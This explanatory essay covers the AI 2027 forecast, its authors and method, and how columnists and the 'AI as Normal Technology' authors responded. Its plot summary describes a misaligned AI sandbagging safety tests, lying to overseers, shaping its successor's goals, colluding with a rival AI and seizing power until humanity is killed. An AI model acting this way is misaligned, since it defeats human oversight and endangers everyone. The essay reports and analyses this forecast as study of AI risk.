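# How newspaper columnists and interviewers treated the AI 2027 forecast

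## What AI 2027 forecast and how it was written

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of artificial intelligence written as a story with dated events. In the story, a leading American company hands more and more of its research to its own AI systems. The systems improve faster as a result, and by December 2027 they reach superintelligence, meaning they are better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The story has two endings. In one, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a committee of officials and executives slows the work down in time and humans stay in charge. Columnists, essayists and podcast hosts argued about the scenario for the next year and a half, and much of the argument was about what kind of document it was.

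### The five authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, when he resigned because he was concerned that the company was putting releasing products quickly ahead of safety. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking about $2 million in shares, though he eventually kept them. That June he and other former employees signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks without retaliation. He then founded the AI Futures Project.

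Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, an American research institute. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and had earlier researched AI safety. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and specialised in forecasting the supply of AI chips. The fifth author, Scott Alexander, writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten.

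Accounts of Alexander's part differ. The byline lists him second of five, while some reference works credit him only with editing. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the other four wrote the content and Alexander volunteered to rewrite it in an engaging style. Alexander claims less in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), where he says he had volunteered part-time since October 2024, did some writing and publicity, and could take no credit for the forecast or most of the writing. The dates and numbers therefore come from the other four, though Alexander, a well-known essayist, contributed to the prose.

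### The forecast of 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rested largely on *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post from August 2021. In it he wrote a history of 2022, then the 2023 that seemed most likely to follow from it, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most stories are written backwards from an ending the author has already chosen, and he wanted to write his in chronological order. He meant to continue past 2026, but OpenAI hired him and the job limited what he could say in public, so the sequel had to wait until he left.

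He published the post more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He foresaw chatbots that people would pay for, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and a struggle between the United States and China over chips. He also described models that write notes to themselves while they work, similar to what developers now call chain of thought. He predicted that in 2025 developers would stop trying to impress each other with bigger models and would let models run longer before answering, and that in 2026 AI assistants would finally become useful.

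He also got a good deal wrong. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the post with him year by year. He had expected enough AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories, and conceded that he had basically missed on this, though he thought the true effect of bots was hard to measure. He had also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He had thought capable agents would come from training language models on games, above all the negotiation game Diplomacy, but developers instead trained them on coding, mathematics and web research problems. American chip controls arrived in 2022, two years earlier than he had predicted.

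An outside assessment, Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), had already graded 35 predictions that the 2021 post made for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 totally correct. Its yearly rows add up to 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong (the printed totals for these two groups are each one too low). The share that were totally correct fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. One person's grading of loosely worded predictions is weak evidence, but few people in 2021 had written down anything comparable. The post shows skill at extending trends a few years ahead. It ended before the point at which AI automates AI research, so its success is little evidence about the part of *AI 2027* that comes after that point.

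### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American developer is in the lead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind, and China's leading company is the fictional DeepCent. The single clear leader is a simplification that is now out of date. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project observed that several companies were competing for the lead and built a new scenario on that premise.

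In mid-2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks for users, are impressive in demonstrations but make mistakes in practice. By the end of the year OpenBrain is building the world's largest data centres and has trained Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. During 2026 Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50%. A cheaper version causes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, and ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington. The Chinese leadership, short of advanced chips, pools the country's AI research around DeepCent and begins to plan a theft.

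Agent-2 follows in January 2027. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and the company keeps it in-house. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. An appendix describes the theft in detail. The spies use an insider's credentials to get into 25 servers, copy a fragment of about 100 gigabytes from each, and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do no serious damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

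Agent-3 arrives in March. It programs better than any human and reasons partly in strings of numbers that people cannot read. By June most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. In July the company announces that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. In September it has Agent-4. One copy is better at AI research than any person, and the company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed.

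Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to training, which rewards success at difficult tasks but, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. Training therefore reinforces whatever scores well. Because its goals differ from its developers', Agent-4 plans to build its successor to serve Agent-4. The researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety tasks, as if it had been putting effort into doing them badly.

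In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks an OpenBrain memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a joint committee with the company to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's rival DeepCent is only two months behind. The story then splits into two versions. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 in one, and six to four against in the other.

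In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 in November, and it is soon advising much of the American government. Through 2028, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their own side to build up arms, and robot factories spread through special economic zones. In 2029 the two systems broker a peace under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The deal is a bargain between two misaligned AIs, though the humans believe it is a treaty between nations. In mid-2030, because people are in the way of its factories, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones then hunt down the survivors.

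In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches separate copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but is much less capable, speeding up research twentyfold compared with Agent-4's seventyfold. The president has OpenBrain absorb its American rivals' computing power to protect its lead. Safer-2 is both readable and aligned. Its descendant Safer-4 is superintelligent by April 2028, so the slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months.

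A treaty with China follows in July 2028. China's AI, still misaligned, secretly betrays its own government in the negotiations. By 2030, a bloodless coup has brought elections to China, and a world government under American control is taking shape. Although this is the happy ending, a small committee holds the real power, and an appendix leaves open whether the committee ever gives it up. Alexander thought "technofeudalism" was a fair word for such an outcome.

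### The milestones and the speed-up

Behind the plot stands a sequence of four milestones, with these dates in the race ending:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 |
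| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human researcher's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The field took decades to reach the first line of this table, and the scenario allows nine months for the rest. AI 2027 justifies this pace with a feedback loop. It divides AI progress into compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. Each has supplied roughly half of recent progress. AI that does research speeds up progress in algorithms, while compute keeps growing at its normal rate. Better algorithms then produce AIs that are better at research, which improve the algorithms further. This is usually called an intelligence explosion.

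Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the forecast, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. Overall progress speeds up less, because algorithmic progress is only half of the total and the other half doesn't speed up. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as before, though the authors give the figure as about 5.

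AI 2027 forecasts that bottlenecks will limit how much faster coding speeds up AI research. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain has a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times normal speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. Extra code brings diminishing returns, and experiments still need computing power no matter how quickly they are coded. To go much faster, the AI has to choose its experiments better, a skill AI 2027 calls research taste. The scenario therefore treats the superhuman researcher as a separate milestone from the superhuman coder. AI 2027 estimates that speeding up algorithmic progress by more than about 25 times requires an AI that chooses experiments better than any human.

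A multiplier measures speed relative to human researchers, so a higher multiplier also means reaching the limits of research sooner. If human researchers would exhaust a line of improvement in five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days.

AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then dividing that time by the expected speed-up. In a hypothetical case where people would need four years and the speed-up averages tenfold, the step takes just under five months. The dates therefore depend heavily on the judgements that AI can be trained in research taste soon after it can be trained to code, and that scarce computing power will slow the loop without stopping it. Nobody could check either judgement in 2025.

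### How the authors worked

Kokotajlo and colleagues drafted AI 2027 by the same rule as the 2021 post. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again several times. They wrote the race ending first, and say they were not steering it towards any particular conclusion.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and scores on standard tests. Its date for the superhuman coder relied on work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person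 years. AI 2027 then allowed for the gap between METR's tidy test tasks and real work, using a model whose equations were disputed in the summer of 2025.

Five research supplements set out the reasoning on timelines, the speed of progress after the superhuman coder, computing power, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates for some of the supplements.

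The team ran wargames to help develop the scenario's politics. In each one, eight to fourteen players spend four hours acting out the arrival of AGI. Past players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The team ran about 25 of these exercises before publication, according to the scenario's foreword. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in world war. Because the game starts in April 2027, with a superhuman coder already built and its weights stolen, the team could learn something from it about how governments might react, but nothing about whether or when the coder would arrive.

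More than a hundred people commented on drafts of AI 2027, though they did not necessarily agree with its dates. The acknowledgements include Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist in the world, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims. Bengio publicly recommended the scenario but added that nobody has a crystal ball. After publication, the AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error a reader found and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

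The authors describe the forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because from 2027 on the AI systems themselves begin to affect the trends. Even so, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project explains that the wargame opens in April 2027 because that is the last moment in the scenario that feels anywhere near a robust prediction. By the scenario's October 2027, the authors compare their task to guessing the moves of a chess player much better than themselves. The committee's vote and both endings, including the death of humanity, come after that point.

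### Why 2027, when most of the authors expected it later

The title AI 2027 caused more confusion than anything in the text. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (their mode), but their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later.

The most likely year in a forecast, or mode, can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 per cent thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The mode is 2027 because that year has the highest probability. The cumulative probability is 30 per cent by the end of 2027, 45 per cent by the end of 2028 and 55 per cent by the end of 2029, so the median is 2029. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and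 still think there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI will *not* have arrived by the end of that year. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but much later.

The authors' actual median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. Alexander explained on the day of release that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

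AI 2027 has AI overtake all humans at everything within about a year of being able to do most of a research engineer's work. The authors called that pace roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be five times slower or faster, which would mean five years or about ten weeks. The start date, by contrast, was on the early side of what they believed.

At publication in April 2025, the point about the mode was in the first footnote. A reader who saw only the title and the headline dates would reasonably have taken 2027 for the year the authors expected. On 22 November 2025, shortly before more reports appeared that the forecast had slipped, the authors moved the point into the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings".

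### Forecast or recommendation

In the foreword to AI 2027, the authors wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and they described the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". They say in a footnote that they hope the events they depict do not happen, which rules out the idea that they hoped to bring them about by predicting them. They also wanted to start a public conversation and to commit themselves to claims specific enough for others to check years later.

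Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is far less likely to be right than a few targeted claims, because every added detail could be wrong. He values such a story as a complement to ordinary forecasting, because writing out each step can show that a possibility is more coherent than it seemed, or that it has plot holes that nobody can fix.

The stated aim of accuracy fits the race ending better than the slowdown ending. The authors wrote the race ending by asking what would happen next. For the slowdown, they went back to October 2027 and looked for the most plausible route to an outcome in which humans keep control. They admit this was harder because they were aiming for a good result from a difficult starting position. They consider the committee's choice to slow down better than its choice to race, but they warn in an appendix that they do not endorse many of the decisions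 in either branch. They published their actual proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Kokotajlo presents it as a plan, not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes to a podcast interview with him.

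## April to June 2025: columns and essays on the scenario

### Kevin Roose in the *New York Times*

On 3 April 2025, the day AI 2027 came out, the *New York Times* ran a column about it by Kevin Roose, its technology columnist. Kokotajlo and Lifland had invited him the week before to their office in a Berkeley co-working space that houses several AI safety groups. In *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Roose describes Kokotajlo writing SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI on a whiteboard, the scenario's four milestones from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence. The dates Kokotajlo gave him for these were close to the published ones.

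Roose called this fantastical and wrote that the AI tools of the day could barely order a burrito on DoorDash without getting stuck. AI 2027 gives the same task to its clumsy agents of mid-2025. But Roose also explained that AI 2027 expects these weaknesses to shrink quickly because AI good enough at coding would speed up AI research.

Roose described the document as "rigorously researched science fiction" that uses its authors' best guesses as plot points. He distinguished it from two earlier texts that he classed as manifestos, *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The phrase was mostly a compliment, but others soon used the comparison with fiction as a criticism, including a writer in *City Journal* and Gary Marcus, who wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the document reminded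 him of a thriller.

Roose sought an outside opinion from Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research lab in Seattle. Farhadi, who had reviewed AI 2027, said he had nothing against forecasts, but this one did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence, or the reality of how things are evolving". The column does not explain which evidence he found lacking. His remark is too strong as a description of the whole document, because AI 2027 had five research supplements and based its account of the period up to 2026 largely on measured trends. The remark better describes its account of the months after March 2027, for which no measurements existed.

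Roose gave some reasons for suspicion. Kokotajlo had told him the year before that there was a 70 per cent chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. Both Kokotajlo and Lifland had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement popular among technology workers that had issued dire warnings about AI for years. In the forecast's favour, Roose cited the 2021 blog post, several of whose predictions had proved prescient, and noted that some of Silicon Valley's largest companies were planning for a world after AGI. He added that other wild-sounding predictions about AI had come true, such as machines passing the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. That last point is weak, since plenty of wild-sounding predictions about AI have also failed. The 2021 post is better evidence because it came from the same forecaster using the same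 method.

Roose agreed with AI 2027 that powerful AI was coming soon, but he wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence. He was also wary of forecasts of smooth, exponential progress without major bottlenecks. His doubt about the coders concerns the five months from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, the step on which the scenario's dates most depend.

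The complaint about bottlenecks is less fair. AI 2027 includes them, which is why its huge workforce of superhuman coders only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. A critic could still argue that the bottlenecks should be tighter, but would have to dispute particular numbers in the supplements, which Roose did not discuss.

He also worried that a dramatic story can slide into apocalyptic fantasy, and that a writer who needs to hold the reader's attention may miss duller outcomes, such as AI being generally well behaved and causing little trouble. AI 2027 has no ending like that. Both branches contain a misaligned Agent-4 and reach superintelligence by the spring of 2028.

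Still, Roose thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing, including when he disagreed with the predictions. He wrote that if powerful AI really was close, people would have to start imagining some very strange futures. His case for the exercise would hold even if every date in the scenario were ten years too early.

Readers of Roose's column alone would have learned little about how the scenario ends. Roose wrote that it ends in late 2027, with Agent-4 making a year's worth of breakthroughs every week and threatening to go rogue, but both endings run to 2030. He then asked Kokotajlo what would happen afterwards, as though AI 2027 had left the matter open. Kokotajlo admitted that he wasn't sure, but the two outcomes he described roughly matched the endings he was about to publish. If things went well, he said, most people's lives might look much the same, while robot factories in special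 economic zones made whatever they needed. If things went badly, perhaps the sky would be full of pollution and the people would be dead.

Six days later a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, complained about this sort of coverage. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) opens with the writer's annoyance at people who were burying the lede, which the writer took to be a strong chance that all humans would be effectively dead in six years. Roose's column fits the complaint, because it mentions the deaths only in a nonchalant remark near the end. But the writer was too definite about the date. AI 2027's authors gave median dates for AGI as late as 2035, so at least one of them thought AGI would probably not exist in six years. The 70 per cent figure that Roose reported had no date attached.

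### Kelsey Piper in *Vox*

Kelsey Piper's article *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025) appeared on *Vox* on 23 May, after running in the site's Future Perfect newsletter, though some reference works date it to April. Piper had founded an effective altruism group as a student at Stanford, and Future Perfect covers the news from that movement's perspective, so she knew the concerns behind the scenario long before she read it.

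Piper starts with the progress readers had seen for themselves over the previous few years. AI, she writes, had gone from producing a few reasonable sentences to producing whole think-tank reports of reasonable quality, from writing no code to writing mediocre code in a small code base, and from making surreal pictures to making short fake videos that could fool people. She asks readers to imagine that this pace continues for a few more years, and that a company decides to build a bigger model for the very expensive and very valuable job of training other models. With the model's help, the company pulls ahead of its competitors, and in 2026 it releases AIs that can more or less do the work of an employee.

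Told this way, the forecast is a chain of small steps, each of which a reader can accept without already believing in superintelligence. This matches how the authors worked for 2025 and 2026, but it makes their change of method for 2027 easy to miss. From then on, the forecast depends on AI accelerating its own development, and in 2025 there was no record of that to extrapolate from.

The *Times* columnist Ross Douthat also relied on the trend in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, the newsletter introducing his podcast interview with Kokotajlo. He wrote that aggressive predictions about AI had tended to be better guides than cautious ones (Douthat, 2025). In Inference Magazine's essay *Review: AI 2027*, the reviewer also expected progress, though more slowly than the authors did. The reviewer was fascinated that the authors could regard their position as conservative and also believe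 that an AI takeover might end the world in 2028.

### The rival account: "AI as Normal Technology"

On 15 April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) defended in detail the duller outcome that Roose had found missing from the scenario. It argued that AI would transform the economy over decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton who had already written a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil*. Their paper came out too soon to be a considered reply to AI 2027, but columnists quickly began to treat the two as a pair.

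They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, at a pace set largely by people and institutions, and that it will remain a tool people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A technology can be normal in this sense and still change the world a great deal, as electricity and the internet did. They offer this view of AI as a description of the present, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They reject fast takeoff and think that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is incoherent.

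Much of the argument depends on separating stages that people tend to confuse. Narayanan illustrated the stages in a World Bank talk with the same title as the paper. A large language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product that uses it. In the next stage, early adopters make simple apps with the editor. The last stage is adaptation, when people reorganise what they do around the technology, which for software might mean programs tailored to each user. Progress is fastest in the first stage, which is the only one that someone who watches only the models sees.

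Each later stage has its own speed limits. A model can do well on tests while a product that depends on it is too unreliable to sell. Users have to be cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed on real patients. Self-driving cars took longer than their makers expected because roads produce many unusual situations that the makers could learn about only by having the cars drive. After that, organisations have to change their habits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

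Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows the difference between inventing something and using it. The company settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Nearly all of the eleven months in between went on trials, manufacturing and review. A perfect AI designer could have saved only those two days, unless it also found a way to speed up the trials.

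AI 2027 depends on AI systems improving themselves, which Narayanan and Kapoor also address in a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape the effects even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, in laws, budgets, supply chains and the time that experiments take, and an AI does not change these by rewriting its own code.

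They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People became powerful mainly through tools and institutions, while their brains stayed much the same as their ancestors'. An AI could likewise be very intelligent but have little power if people were careful about what they connected it to. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to concentrate on controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

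The plot of AI 2027 contains an objection to relying on the distinction between intelligence and power. People hand power to Agent-5, so it does not need to seize it at the start. They do this because it gives good advice, China has a similar system, and officials who ignore the advice fear falling behind. The distinction therefore protects people only if they are willing to withhold power even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor think that they generally will be, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think that a race between two countries would weaken that caution.

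The paper is weakest on this point because it leaves out military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the subject is hard to analyse without classified information, and they promise further work. They also dismiss talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China as shrill. But much of AI 2027 is about that race, including the theft of Agent-2's weights, the arms build-up of 2028, and a president who fears that slowing down would let China win. A theory of slow adoption that leaves out armed forces does little to address these events.

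A later essay in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, addressed the missing subject, military AI, and called it an abnormal technology. Armed forces compete to adopt new systems before anyone knows how well they work. The experiments often harm outsiders, and secrecy limits criticism. The factors that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slowing adoption in hospitals and offices are therefore weak on the battlefield, and sometimes they speed it up. The essay's evidence, from weapons already in use in Sudan and elsewhere, shows that AI can spread quickly where states feel threatened, but not that they would entrust a whole economy to it.

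Another critic argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor move from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then to the claim that it is normal. The first claim can be true without the others, since a technology could take thirty years to spread and still end up unlike anything before it.

### Joshua Rothman's "Two Paths for A.I."

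In late May, Joshua Rothman compared the two documents in *Two Paths for A.I.* (2025), an essay for his column in *The New Yorker*. He had first talked to Kokotajlo the year before, around the time Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Now he interviewed Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor in one afternoon, which disoriented him. All three were experts describing the same technology, yet he could find hardly any common ground between them.

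Rothman attributed some of the gap to background. He suggested that people in Silicon Valley are drawn to visions of rapid change, while East Coast academics recoil from them and are tired of hype. There is probably some truth in this, but it does not help a reader decide who is right, since living in Berkeley does not make Kokotajlo's forecast less likely to come true.

Rothman found common ground between the two accounts in human responsibility. He imagined the workplace of the future as a cognitive factory. Workers in ordinary factories rely on guards, procedures and clear lines of accountability to stay safe beside machines much stronger than they are, and people who work beside thinking machines would need something similar. Whichever forecast turned out to be right, Rothman wanted people to assert control rather than remain passive.

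This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address how much time there will be, which is what most of the dispute is about. Real factories became safer over many decades, often after terrible accidents, as inspectors, courts and unions learned what was needed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be a similar period to learn how to make AI safe. AI 2027 allows only months, even in the slowdown ending, which is too little time for anyone to work out a safety regime by trial and error.

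The two sides also want different kinds of control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean many separate defences across society. They warn that drastic measures to contain superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In AI 2027's more hopeful branch, control comes from concentrating computing power in one company under a small committee. A government that took one of these courses would have to reject much of the other. Rothman calls for asserting control but does not make the hardest choice, which is between these two courses.

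### Where the dispute over speed lies

The two documents disagree partly because they measure different things. In AI 2027, the speed-up happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which uses its own AI for research. It can begin without hospitals, schools or car makers adopting anything. Slow adoption in the wider economy is therefore poor evidence against an intelligence explosion. To refute one, a critic has to show that the research would stall, perhaps because experiments need too much computing power or because AI cannot learn to choose good ones. Roose had a similar doubt about the coders.

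Slow adoption matters more for the next part of the scenario, in which a superintelligence in a data centre has to reach the outside world before it can build robots or weapons. In AI 2027 it does this within about two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the speed of adoption as an open question. Those who expect rapid change argue that a very capable AI could solve its own deployment problems, adapting to each organisation and learning on the job in ways current systems cannot. They also argue that commercial and geopolitical rivals would push each other to adopt it. Those who expect slow change reply that regulation, legal liability and the need for infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the AI is.

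The survey finds mixed evidence. People took up AI tools at unprecedented speed, which suggests that the barriers are lower than they were for electricity, but the effect on the economy as a whole had not shown up. AI may really be spreading slowly, or this may be the early part of what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on reorganising and measured productivity rises only later. The historical cases can't settle the matter because they all concern technologies that could not help with their own adoption.

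Later columnists kept using the same two views. Derek Thompson, for example, called the "normal" essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it were wrong and AI began to build better versions of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* by separating two of their arguments. Their case that jobs will change slowly depends on slow diffusion. They argue for resilience on different grounds: keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, and one failure there would defeat the effort. This makes their position clearer than it was in 2025, and it means that evidence of faster diffusion would weaken their forecast about jobs more than their policy advice.

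By November 2026, some of the people who disagreed about speed had reached a position close to Rothman's. Kokotajlo discussed the question on a podcast with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower change. According to the host, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo put it above 50. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that a serious plan was needed at either number. This agreement was narrower than the one Rothman had hoped for, because Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept a number like 20 per cent as the starting point for policy.

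### Ethan Zuckerman in *Prospect*

Ethan Zuckerman, an American scholar of media and the internet, drew the same contrast a week after Rothman in his column for *Prospect*, a British monthly. In *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), published on 3 June, he counted Kokotajlo among the "AI prophets" and wrote that the best way to attract attention in technology is to make bold claims. He considered the Princeton paper important and much less hyped.

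Zuckerman was deeply sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, and he added an example. Nine years earlier Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had declared that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but it employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The example supports the idea that a profession can use a great deal of AI without disappearing. It is less useful against AI 2027, which forecasts systems that can do everything a radiologist does, because each of the Mayo Clinic's models does only a small part of the job.

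He objected to the word "normal", which suggested to him that AI behaves in understandable ways, like the technologies people already know. His counter-example was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about 24 hours in May 2025, Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with false claims about a "white genocide" of farmers in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked it why, Grok replied that its system prompt, the standing instructions a company sends to a chatbot along with each user's question, required it to accept the story as true.

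Zuckerman saw two plausible explanations. An engineer told to make Grok agree with Musk's politics might have botched the instruction, so that it affected every answer, or Grok might have invented a convincing account of its own behaviour. He thought either would show how weird these systems already were. The second explanation is stranger than the first, which describes a fairly ordinary workplace mistake of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

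His better argument came from more than forty years of programming. When a program went wrong, the fault was always in his instructions, and he could find and correct it. Nobody writes out a large AI model's behaviour like that. The model extracts patterns from billions of documents, and its makers then add rules to suppress the faults they notice. The leaked instructions for Anthropic's chatbot Claude contain hundreds of such rules, including one against citing a named white supremacist.

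This is a real difference from earlier software, but it does little to weaken the paper's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe the relation between a technology and society, and a technology can spread slowly through hospitals even if nobody understands how it works inside. A reviewer for *Jotwell*, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, noticed the same ambiguity and thought it useful, because the label invites a "constructive misinterpretation" that could make it as successful a catchphrase as "surveillance capitalism". Zuckerman's unease is more relevant to whether people can keep AI under control than to how fast it will spread, and on control he was closer to Kokotajlo than the rest of his column implied.

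### What the columnists accepted, doubted and left out

Roose, Douthat and Zuckerman all took Kokotajlo's worries about controlling AI seriously, but none of them adopted his dates. Douthat thought even slower change would bring milder versions of the same troubles, and joked that he was not moving his family to a bunker in Alaska. Roose expected powerful AI soon but doubted the forecast's account of how it would arrive. Zuckerman accepted that AI was strange and hard to constrain, but agreed with those who expect decades of gradual adoption.

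Zuckerman also didn't mention that AI speeds up AI research in the scenario. His summary of AI 2027 moves straight from agents that surpass humans to an arms race and a bioweapon. Readers of *Prospect* had no way of knowing why anyone would pick a date as early as 2027, and the forecast looked more like a prophecy than it is. He also put the bioweapon in the mid-2030s, while AI 2027 has it in the middle of 2030. Roose and Piper both explained how AI speeds up its own development, but neither Roose nor Zuckerman mentioned METR's measurements of task length, which AI 2027 used to date the superhuman coder. Those measurements would have been more useful than the plot to a reader who wanted to check the forecast against events.

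Roose, Douthat's newsletter and Zuckerman also did not mention that 2027 was only the most likely year. Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years. That was about right for Kokotajlo, whose median was 2028, but wrong for colleagues with later medians. Zuckerman wrote "within two years", which is sooner than in the scenario. The information was in the scenario's first footnote, and Alexander had subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

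The authors had not made it easy for columnists to report their timelines accurately. They chose the title, and the AI Futures Project did not give the full range of their median forecasts in its footnotes until November 2025. Kokotajlo also told Roose in an interview before the release that the team predicted AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

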